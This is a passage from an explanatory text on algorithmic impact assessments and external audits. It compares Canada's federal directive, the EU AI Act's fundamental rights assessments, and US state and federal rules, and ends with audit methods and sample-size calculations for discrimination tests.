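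| Notice | None | A plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The notice, and a published description of the system | As for Level III |
| Human decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person must make the final decision | As for Level III |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff complete them |
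| Special approval | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the data and the model for bias, monitor outcomes, and tell people how to challenge a decision.

Peer review lets outsiders examine the system, but the department selects the reviewers, who can be contractors it pays. Instead of using an expert, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department.

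### An invented system goes through the form

Suppose a federal department, rather than a city, wants the program that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks. Its officials give the program 14 points for the project, 10 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 29 for impact and 28 for data. The raw score is 94, or 55.6% of the maximum, which falls in Level III. The table shows what happens if some answers change.

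| Version of the answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards just below the 80% mark | 94 | 60 | 94 | 55.6% | III |
| Slightly better safeguards | 94 | 62 | 79.9 | 47.3% | II |
| Every possible safeguard | 94 | 77 | 79.9 | 47.3% | II |
| Officials cannot answer risk questions worth 10 points | 84 | 60 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| A riskier program with every possible safeguard | 104 | 77 | 88.4 | 52.3% | III |

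Good mitigation answers can therefore lower a system's level, but only by one, and only if its raw score is not far above a boundary. To drop from Level III to Level II, a system needs a raw score of roughly 86 to 99. Within that range, a difference of two mitigation points can mean that the department no longer has to leave the final decision to a person, run training courses, publish a description of the program or get its most senior official's approval. The same can happen if the department's ignorance lowers the raw score by ten points.

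The deduction reasonably rewards departments for taking precautions. But a better audit trail does little to make up for a claimant's loss of a guaranteed human decision. The deduction also makes outside approval rare. A system with good mitigation answers would need a raw score of about 151 out of 169 before it required Treasury Board approval.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat specifies that a department can't lower its level just by carrying out the duties that the level imposes. It has to complete a new assessment with updated information. But every department should fill in the form twice anyway, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so it can earn the missing points in between. An earlier version of the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the score and level on the page, and officials may use it as many times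 as they need. A conscientious team could use this to find out which changes would make a system safer, but a team in a hurry could use it to find out which answers to change to get a lower score.

### What the Canadian scheme leaves out

Canadian officials started drafting their scheme before AI Now published its design, so they did not necessarily reject the parts of that design that their scheme lacks. But people affected by a Canadian system still cannot do what those parts would allow.

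| AI Now design | Canadian scheme | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Review before purchase | Assessment at the start of design, then again before launch | Publication before the department commits itself, since only the final results must be public |
| Public notice of existing and planned systems | Published assessments, and notices to users from Level II | A duty to list every planned system |
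| Self-assessment | The questionnaire | Little, though most answers are short |
| Access for outside researchers | Peer review from Level II, by reviewers the department selects | Continuing access, and a say for communities in who gets it |
| Comment period | Points for consultation | A right to comment and have the comments considered |
| Right to challenge the assessment | Recourse against individual decisions | A way for the public to challenge the assessment or stop the system |
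| Renewal with new comments | Scheduled updates, and updates after changes | A fixed interval and a new comment period |

A department could get none of the 10 points for consultation and still earn the deduction, because the other 67 mitigation points are 87% of the total.

The more serious omission is the right to challenge. A claimant whose benefit stops can appeal that decision, but has no route under the directive to argue that officials underrated the program's impact and should have classed it as Level III. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat can pursue a department that breaks the rules, and the consequences can include any measure that federal financial law allows. Departments therefore answer to a body within the same government, and the people affected can't make it act.

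Canada's scheme also has strengths that the AI Now design lacks. It is binding, it adjusts the duties to the level of risk, and at the higher levels it keeps a person responsible for the final decision. The government also reserves the right to test vendors' proprietary software and to authorise outsiders to audit it. This partly addresses the trade secrecy problem, though the government decides whether any outsider can have access.

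### How many systems have an assessment

In November 2025 Canada's government published its first register of the AI systems that federal institutions use or are developing. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. They counted what the entries disclosed, then coded how each description dealt with data, staff judgement, training and uncertainty. They studied only what departments wrote, and did not test the systems or watch anyone use them.

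Few of the entries had a completed impact assessment, although Das and colleagues don't say how many. They cite a separate count, from a register of automated government tools kept at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 tools (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment.

Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the duty to systems that make or support administrative decisions. A translation tool or an office chatbot may not need an assessment. In the federal register, 44% of systems were still in development and only 39%, or about 160, were in production. To calculate a compliance rate, one would divide the number of published assessments by the number of systems in production that support administrative decisions.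 Neither study gives the number of such systems, so an outsider cannot tell a system that needs no assessment from one whose department never published the required assessment.

Knowing who uses a system also doesn't show how much it affects the public. Of the registered systems, 86% were for government employees, including a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. This tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review or interpret the flags. The effect on travellers would depend heavily on whether an officer treated a flag as a hint or as an order to search someone.

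They found similar gaps throughout the register. Almost a quarter of entries (24.4%) did not specify what data the system used. Departments rarely described how they trained staff to recognise a system's mistakes, and many did not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification where errors are certain. Departments wrote much more about speed and workload.

Some software is missing from the register, at least by name. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. The department says Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that doesn't use AI or make decisions. But the directive's definition isn't limited to AI and includes any technology that assists an official's judgement. Departments decide for themselves whether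 a system is in scope, and the public has no formal opportunity to dispute their decision, although the AI Now design would provide one.

The Government of Canada calls the register an early version and plans to replace it with an improved one. Officials assembled it from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. Officials would have needed fewer of the other sources if assessments had been published for every system the directive covers, though systems outside the directive would still have been missing from those assessments.

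One published assessment covers software used for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The software identifies claims that officers don't need to recalculate because the result would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which officials produced with an earlier version of the form, gives the software a raw score of 30 and places it in Level I, so the department did not need peer review or have to notify claimants. Officials wrote that officers would recalculate a claim if the client asked about it, but claimants who have never heard of the software have less reason to ask.

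### The visa system, as officials and applicants described it

Even a complete and published assessment may miss what matters most to the people affected. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in the system that sorts visitor visa applications from outside Canada. They compared the department's impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency, with what applicants wrote on the discussion site Reddit. Three of the researchers had also worked on the register study.

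The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, meaning they meet the basic conditions for a visa. An officer still checks whether these applicants are admissible to Canada. The system cannot refuse anyone, and officers don't see its rules or analysis. The department therefore rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and the form placed the system in Level II.

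The peer review was favourable and praised the model's transparency. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. The reviewers suggested that the department try more complex models, but it kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This is a good example of officials giving up some possible accuracy to make a system easier to understand, but only officials and reviewers could understand this one. The assessment gave little detail about which features of an application the model used, and the department had not published many of the documents behind its answers, such as its bias tests. Only 9 of the 65 risk questions called for a long answer.

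To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, written between June 2021 and September 2025. A program grouped the posts into 42 topics. Three of these topics, covering about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas, and the researchers read and coded those posts by hand.

Applicants tried to work out the rules from one another's results. One said a friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. The refusal letter listed insufficient assets as a reason. Others asked whether their nationality or an existing American visa would affect the outcome. The assessment covered bias testing for gender but had little on nationality or wealth. Applicants still could not find out how much money was enough, even though the department's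 model was explainable.

Applicants and their families also wrote about delays. In one thread, an applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for a birth in November and was afraid that a second refusal would harm later applications. The department had treated refusals as reversible because people can apply again, but a later visa would not help her if it arrived after the birth. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment neglected delay as a harm. They add that automatic approval speeds up cases that were already simple and offers little to people with complicated ones.

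The evidence shows what the assessment left out much more clearly than what the system did. About 160 Reddit posts cannot represent all applicants, because people chose whether to post, those with bad news had more reason to, and deleted posts were missing. The applicants did not know how the system had sorted their files, and officers made every refusal. Waiting times could have risen because of staff shortages or a surge in applications, and might have risen further without the system. Only the department has the records needed to separate these causes, which would require comparing waiting times by nationality and complexity before and after it introduced the system.

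A system that can only approve applications could still do harm, which weakens the department's main argument that it does none. When one group of applicants moves to a faster queue, the effect on everyone else depends on how the department uses the officers' freed time. Everyone gains if officers spend it on complicated cases, but the other applicants may wait as long as before if the department cuts staff. Officers don't see the system's analysis, but an officer who receives a file to check for eligibility may guess that the system did not approve it.

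### The case for a standard form

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presents the form as a way for departments to understand and manage their risks, with duties that increase with the impact level. It makes sense for the department to complete the form because its staff know the program, the data and the law better than outsiders do, and can still change the design. Standard questions save each team from writing its own and make it harder to skip an awkward subject. Reisman and colleagues favoured standardised self-assessment because it makes evaluations comprehensive and comparable and builds expertise inside agencies.

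A quick form can also cover many systems, which is the best argument for Canada's approach. The full AI Now process, with public comments and outside researchers, would be excessive for hundreds of chatbots and search tools. The low number of published assessments partly supports this argument, because departments that publish few when they only have to fill in a questionnaire would probably complete even fewer under a more demanding scheme.

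The count also weakens the argument, because the main advantage of a quick form is that departments can use it everywhere, and the public cannot confirm that they do. The visa study raises a different problem. Officials knew their model well, and their answers may all have been accurate, but they had less reason to ask what a year of waiting does to a family. The form includes questions about how long an impact lasts, but nobody had the standing to object to the department's answer.

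The levels are also limited as a way to compare systems. Two systems at Level II have similar total scores, but one may have reached that level because its officials knew less about it, and a reader who sees only the levels will not notice.

The government has responded to criticism. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress. The 2025 revision of the form added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrule a system, and use these records to correct it. Peer reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system, and departments would send the Secretariat a summary before launch. These proposals would add evidence from real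 use and make careless answers riskier, but they would not give claimants a way to challenge the assessment.

Several of the remaining faults would be easy to fix without making the form much longer. Departments could publish the first version before they sign a contract, while critics could still change their minds. Mitigation points could count in a department's favour without lowering the level that determines whether a person must make the final decision. A public audit office could check a sample of answers against the files. If unknown answers to risk questions received the highest score instead of the lowest, departments would have a strong reason to get the facts from vendors before buying.

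## Impact assessments required by law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require impact assessments from public bodies at every level of government and from some private companies, whereas Canada's questionnaire applies only to federal departments. Article 27 calls them fundamental rights impact assessments. They deal with the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination and help with housing. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027, after an amendment in July 2026 delayed it.

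According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), the European Parliament secured Article 27 of the Act because the European Commission's draft emphasised fundamental rights but did too little to protect them. Most of the Act is product safety law, which requires a vendor to show that its system meets technical requirements before selling it, but Article 27 concerns how a particular deployer uses the system.

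### Who must assess, and when

Article 27 of the AI Act, as amended, requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to do an impact assessment when they use a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and critical infrastructure, but Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. Any company that uses AI to score people's credit, or to assess and price their life or health insurance, must also do an assessment. A private employer that screens job applicants with software does not have to, although hiring is on the list. The amended text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

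If the city in the benefits example were in the EU, the Act would probably cover its fraud-ranking program. The Act probably wouldn't cover a program that only follows rules written by officials, though Canada's directive would, because the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A vendor can also register a listed product as not high-risk if it concludes that the product poses no significant risk. The fraud-ranking program shouldn't qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

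The city must finish the assessment before it first uses the program, which may be long after it signs the contract. It can reuse an assessment from a similar case, or one that the vendor has already done. This saves work, but a vendor may not know that this city stops a family's payments during an investigation. If the city later believes that something in the assessment has changed, it must update the assessment.

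| Required element | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The program ranks claims, and investigators start at the top |
| How long and how often it will use it | Every week for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants, their children and their landlords |
| The specific risks of harm to those people | Honest families miss rent while an investigation is open |
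| How people will oversee it | An investigator reads the file before any visit |
| What the city will do if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager can restore payments within two days |

The city does not have to consult claimants or compare the program with random checks or with buying nothing. The article sets no level of risk at which the city must abandon the program.

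### Who sees the result

The city must send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that oversees AI products, but it doesn't need the authority's approval. Deployers may not have to notify anyone if an authority has allowed emergency use of a system, for example for public security. EU data protection law is stricter, because an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

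How much the public can see depends on who deploys a system and what it is used for. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. Banks and insurers have no such duty. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a restricted section, without the summary.

Public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents. Under the preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that authority should respond without undue delay. This gives claimants an indirect route to a forum if they can persuade an equality body to take an interest.

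The penalty for ignoring Article 27 is unclear. Breaches of a deployer's general duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 27 is not on the list of provisions that carry this fine. Member states must still set penalties for every infringement of the Act, so the consequences will vary by country. Each country also decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. The Act is more specific about misleading a regulator. A company that gives an authority false or incomplete information in reply to a request, including one about its impact assessment, risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

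### What the 2026 amendment changed

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites late technical standards, slow progress in setting up national authorities, and the significant rise in costs expected under the original date. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

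These reasons are stronger for vendors, who need standards to build to, than for deployers. The city can work out which families could miss their rent without a technical standard, but it needs information from the vendor and an authority to notify.

If a product was on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to its deployers only after its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The preamble extends this grace period to later copies of the same model. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring product in 2029 might therefore never have to do an assessment, if the vendor first sold the product in 2027 and hasn't redesigned it.

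Many deployers already do a data protection assessment, and the old text required the rights assessment to "complement" it where the two overlapped. Since the amendment, a deployer can refer to sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in, but the rights assessment must still cover all six elements.

There is no official template yet for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and is recruiting deployers to try it on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version.

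The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed people who build, sell and use AI in fields such as education, policing and public benefits, and found that many of them did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. It also urged the EU to implement the AI Act on time. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the interviews and the report's main topics.

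### Rating one right

Article 27 lists what an assessment must contain, but not how to judge whether a risk is serious. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written by the European civil-society organisation ECNL with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase process, mainly for public authorities. The guide calls it "inherently dangerous" to reduce the assessment to a checklist, and says the assessment should inform the decision to deploy, not justify it afterwards.

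*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents a version of Mantelero's method for rating the risks. This version is for EU-funded research projects and is not official guidance on the Act. The assessor plans the work, defines its scope and identifies the rights at risk, then analyses and manages each risk. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assessor rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

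In Mantelero's approach, likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many of the people concerned are exposed to it. Severity depends on how serious the harm is and how hard it is to undo. Suppose the city applies this approach to the right to housing assistance. In a trial, investigators checked 2,000 of the 40,000 households and found that 1,500 had done nothing wrong. When an investigation starts, the city stops the household's payments for an average of six weeks.

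| What the city rates | Evidence | Rating now | Rating if payments continue until an official finds evidence of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that an honest family under investigation loses payments | It happens every time | Very high | Low |
| Exposure among all claimants | 1,500 of 40,000 households, or under 4% | Low | Low |
| **Likelihood** | | **Medium** | **Low** |
| Gravity | Six weeks of missed rent can lead to eviction | High | High |
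| Difficulty of undoing the harm | Back payments do not restore a lost home | Very high | Very high |
| **Severity** | | **Very high** | **Very high** |

The safeguard makes the harm less likely but no less severe when it occurs. To reduce the severity, the city would need another measure, such as an agreement with landlords not to evict tenants during an investigation. It would then rate the effects on other rights separately, including the effect of home visits on privacy and family life. Unlike in Canada's formula, better protection for housing can't make up for intrusive visits.

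The ratings still depend on judgement. The city rated exposure as low because it measured it across all claimants. If 4,000 of the households have a single parent and 900 of those were wrongly investigated, exposure in that group is 22.5%, and the same harm could move up a level. An assessor who wants a lower rating can choose a larger population. The advantage over a total score is that critics can see and dispute this choice.

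It also helps if someone else checks the ratings. Mantelero's research version has one questionnaire for the researchers and another for reviewers, but Article 27 doesn't require a reviewer. Small deployers at least have a free desktop program from Catalonia's data protection authority, which rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

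### The same program in a data protection assessment

A data protection assessment of the same program would start with the information it uses. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is a 64-page form from Catalonia that combines both kinds of assessment. Its data protection part covers the purpose and legal basis of the processing, children's data, accuracy, how much data the organisation collects, how long it keeps them, and people's rights to see, correct and delete their data.

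The city might do well on all of this and still stop 1,500 honest families' payments. It could have a legal basis for every data field, delete the scores after a year and let claimants correct their records. EU data protection law requires organisations to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, so a thorough assessor could note that families missed rent. But *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* found that guidance had concentrated on data protection and covered other rights less.

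In some respects, the data protection assessment requires more. The Catalan form has sections on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and on the opinions of the people concerned, neither of which is among Article 27's six elements. The city could therefore improve its rights assessment by cross-referencing these sections, but could weaken it by citing only a chapter on data security in response to the question about harm.

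### Dutch and Council of Europe variants

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021, is a structured discussion. Managers, lawyers, data specialists and others discuss why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and techniques it uses, and how staff will act on its output. For each right affected, they then consider how serious the interference is, whether the system would achieve its aim, and whether a less intrusive method would work. The benefits department would have to justify using its program instead of random checks, which Article 27 does not require.

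The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary assessment method called HUDERIA in 2024. Assessors first analyse the context, which helps them decide whether a system needs a full assessment. They then involve the people affected, rate the risks, plan how to reduce them, and repeat the work as circumstances change. They judge the severity of a harm by its scale, the number of people it reaches and whether it can be reversed.

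### American duties: one repeal, two rewrites

In 2024 Colorado passed what its supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. The law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out annual impact assessments. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that critics objected from the start to the law's broad scope, potential burden on businesses and uncertainty over how to comply.

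The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, less than two months before the original was due to take effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, which also appear in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. No Colorado company had to produce an assessment under the 2024 law, so the repeal is evidence about the law's political support but not about whether the assessments would have worked.

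Colorado's new law drops the assessments. When an automated tool materially influences an important decision about consumers, the law gives them rights and imposes transparency and documentation duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. A rejected borrower may gain more from these rights than from an assessment in the lender's files, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for patterns across borrowers before the lender starts using the system.

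California instead used privacy law. Its privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 that require larger businesses to assess risks before they sell personal data, process sensitive data or use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. The agency had narrowed its drafts after businesses objected, partly by covering only automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The rules took effect in January 2026 but gave businesses until the end of 2027 to assess processing already under way. Businesses must send the agency summary information, and the full assessment if it asks. The rules don't apply to government bodies, so a Californian city could buy the benefits program without an assessment.

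A 2024 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued under President Biden, required federal agencies to conduct impact assessments for AI that affected people's rights or safety. President Trump's administration replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which kept the assessments for "high-impact" AI but dropped several duties, including specific steps against algorithmic discrimination. Agencies had a year to comply. They must record a system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review the work. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

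### The regimes side by side

The table shows who has to act under each set of rules, and what follows.

| Regime | Trigger | Assessor | Consultation | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27, from December 2027 | First use of a listed system by a public body or public-service provider, or in credit scoring or life and health insurance | Deployer | None required | A summary, for public authorities outside policing and migration | Depends on national law |
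| EU data protection law | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | Organisation that controls the data | People concerned, where appropriate | None required | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; each country decides for public bodies |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | None, since the new law has no assessment | None | None | None | Up to $20,000 per violation of the law's other duties |
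| California privacy rules | Sale of personal data, use of sensitive data, automated significant decisions and some other uses | Business | Staff involved in the processing; outsiders optional | None, but the agency receives summary information | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before adjustment for inflation |
| US federal agencies, 2025 memorandum | Use of high-impact AI | Agency, with an internal reviewer | Users and the public, where appropriate | A list of AI uses, but not the assessments | No fine; the agency must stop the use or obtain a waiver |

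The Colorado figure comes from ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In every regime with an assessment, the organisation that wants to use the system writes it. None of these regimes gives the people affected a firm right to take part, although some voluntary methods do.

### How firms reshape the duty

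Andrew Selbst, who had proposed impact assessments for police software in 2017, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that they have two purposes. They are meant to make a firm think about social harms while it can still change the design, and to create records from which regulators can learn how firms build systems and what rules would help.

A regulator can't achieve the first purpose alone, because only the firm knows enough about its product. The law therefore has to leave the firm some discretion, and Selbst expects the firm to use it to serve its own priorities, chiefly profit and avoiding liability. An open question about who might be hurt can become a form that the compliance department fills in. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's studies of American employers, who responded to civil rights laws with written policies and complaints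 procedures. Courts came to accept these as signs of compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

Colorado's original law would have been a good test of this prediction. According to ArentFox Schiff, a company needed impact assessments, among other things, to qualify for the law's "safe harbor" against enforcement by the attorney general. That gives a company good reason to produce an assessment that will satisfy a lawyer, and less reason to record doubts that might be used against it.

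Selbst still supports assessments. He argues that over time they can change what professionals inside a firm regard as normal work, and that a regulator can learn something even from poor records. If 300 cities report the same "low" risk to housing, for example, an authority can ask how they all reached that rating. To do this, the authority must receive the documents and have staff to read them. Article 27 meets the first condition by requiring deployers to submit the completed template. California's agency receives only summary information unless it asks for more, and Colorado has given up this source of evidence.

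### Cost, secrecy and publication

Companies object first to the cost. An assessment takes time from lawyers and engineers, and a small firm has fewer of both. ArentFox Schiff reports that critics in Colorado said the duties would stifle innovation. A firm that works in several places may also have to describe the same product in several formats. The EU's cross-references and shared template partly address this complaint, and the duty to assess only the first use limits the work. The complaint is stronger where a law requires a new assessment every year, even if the system has not changed.

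The second objection is that publication may reveal secrets. A vendor may fear that competitors will learn from a published assessment how its product works, and a city may fear that fraudsters will learn which claims attract attention. Staff may also be less candid, leaving out their worst fears if they expect a journalist or a claimant's lawyer to read the document.

In 2021 more than 100 civil-society organisations, led by the network European Digital Rights, called on the EU to make deployers of high-risk systems conduct impact assessments and publish them. They argued that people can't correct a document they haven't seen. A claimant who reads that the city rated exposure as low could point out that it had counted the wrong population, an error that a regulator with hundreds of files might easily miss. Publication also lets one city learn from another's mistakes.

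Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold most of what Article 27 requires. The six elements describe the city's procedures, the people affected, the risks to them and the available remedies, none of which reveals a vendor's code. The city could withhold the signs of fraud that the program looks for and publish the rest. Keeping a published assessment candid is harder, because the most useful passages may also be the most embarrassing. One solution is to send the full assessment to the regulator and publish a detailed version without the legally sensitive parts, provided the regulator checks that the two agree. The EU's arrangement is similar for most public authorities, but the public gets only a summary, and no one has a stated duty to compare it with the full assessment.

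## Auditing a system from outside without its owner's help

Anyone who doubts a published assessment can try to test the system directly, usually without the owner's agreement. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) compares five designs for such tests on internet platforms.

SABRE was a flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and American often listed its own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential listing was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 a US regulator ordered the owners of booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each one, to anyone who asked. Without such an order, outsiders have to rely on the information they can get themselves. The table covers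 five audit designs and two related methods, data donation and matched applications.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can show | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The program's code | A reading of its rules | Which factors the program uses | Behaviour also depends on data |
| User survey | Questions to ordinary users | What they remember | Patterns worth testing | Memory is poor, and causes stay mixed |
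| Scraping | Automated requests for web pages | Copies of the pages | What a site shows the public | Sites block scrapers and personalise pages |
| Sock puppets | Fake accounts that programs run | What the platform shows each account | Whether one trait changes the output | Platforms ban them, and they may not behave like people |
| Recruited users | Set tasks for paid or volunteer testers | Results that the testers save | How the output varies between people or places | Testers cost money and differ in many ways |
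| Data donation | Records of volunteers' own use | What real people received | Exposure over months or years | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Matched applications | Applications that differ in one trait | Replies, scores or rejections | Whether the trait affects decisions | Small gaps need thousands of applications |

### Reading the code and asking the users

A disclosure rule like SABRE's would reveal less about a modern system. A discriminatory program is unlikely to contain a line that checks someone's race and treats them worse. It may combine so many variables that nobody can predict its behaviour without putting in actual values. Reddit published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and investigators had to feed data into the code and watch the result to find out. Publication can also help people who want to cheat,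 which is why Reddit kept its defence against fake votes secret.

An auditor can survey users without the owner's help, but their answers are unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% in other surveys when researchers compared what people reported doing with what they had done. Causes are also hard to separate. If poorer users report worse search results, the platform may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. People are also reluctant to discuss their income or health, two subjects on which discrimination does a lot of damage.

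Data donation solves the memory problem. Volunteers install a browser extension that saves what a site shows them, or they use their right under EU law to request a copy of their personal data from the company, and then pass it on. If the city in the benefits example were in the EU, claimants could request their files and pool them. They might discover that most people under investigation had recently moved house, but they could not tell whether moving had raised their scores, because recent movers often differ from other claimants in other ways.

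### Scripts, fake accounts and recruited people

Scraping is best for counting what a site makes public. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix page after another and found that the company sorted its films into 76,897 narrow categories. But auditors can't learn how a site treats a particular kind of customer if their scraper looks like an anonymous visitor.

An auditor can test a system from outside using sock puppets, which are fake accounts run by a program. The auditor might create 200 identical accounts, pick half of them at random to read articles about retirement, and then compare the job advertisements that each half receives. Sock puppets also let auditors test how a system responds to sensitive traits, such as HIV status, without exposing any real patient. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*,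 built browsing profiles associated with particular demographic groups and explained how to train and verify them. Verification matters because a platform that never recognised an account as a Black woman's would treat it like all the others, and the audit would find no discrimination even if it existed. The accounts also put false data into the system, and enough of them could change the behaviour under test.

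Sandvig and colleagues preferred recruited users, mainly for legal reasons. They thought US law might well treat running a program that poses as a user as a crime, but would be very unlikely to punish a person paid to do the same searches. An auditor could hire testers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, or look for volunteers. On the website BiddingForTravel, customers of the travel company Priceline shared the prices they had bid for hotel rooms and whether the bids had succeeded. They came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

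### How many applications a matched test needs

In a matched-application test, as in the 2004 résumé experiment, the auditor gives each application a white-sounding or Black-sounding name at random and compares the callback rates. Random assignment allows a conclusion about cause, because a better layout or a longer work history is as likely to help one group as the other, and in a large test these advantages roughly cancel out. Human testers who apply in person, by contrast, always differ in more than one respect and may behave differently because they expect discrimination. But names can suggest age or social class as well as race, so a careful auditor uses several for each group.

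Chance will still produce some gap. To judge whether a gap is too large for chance, auditors can use a test of the difference between two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

- p₁ and p₂ are the callback rates of the two groups.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications.
- p is the callback rate for both groups together.

If the name made no difference, Z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only 5% of tests. Auditors who use a 5% significance level therefore treat a result outside that range as evidence of a real difference.

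Suppose employers call back 10% of applicants with one kind of name and 8% with the other. A test with 300 applications per group would produce 30 callbacks against 24, and Z would be 0.86, well within the range of chance. With 3,200 per group, the counts would be 320 and 256, and Z would be 2.8. The gap is two percentage points in both tests, but only the larger test gives good evidence that it is real.

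An auditor should work out the number before starting. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that if the gap exists, the test will detect it four times out of five. The number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 10% and 8%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 applications per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap takes about four times as many.

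| Callback rates | Applications needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 |

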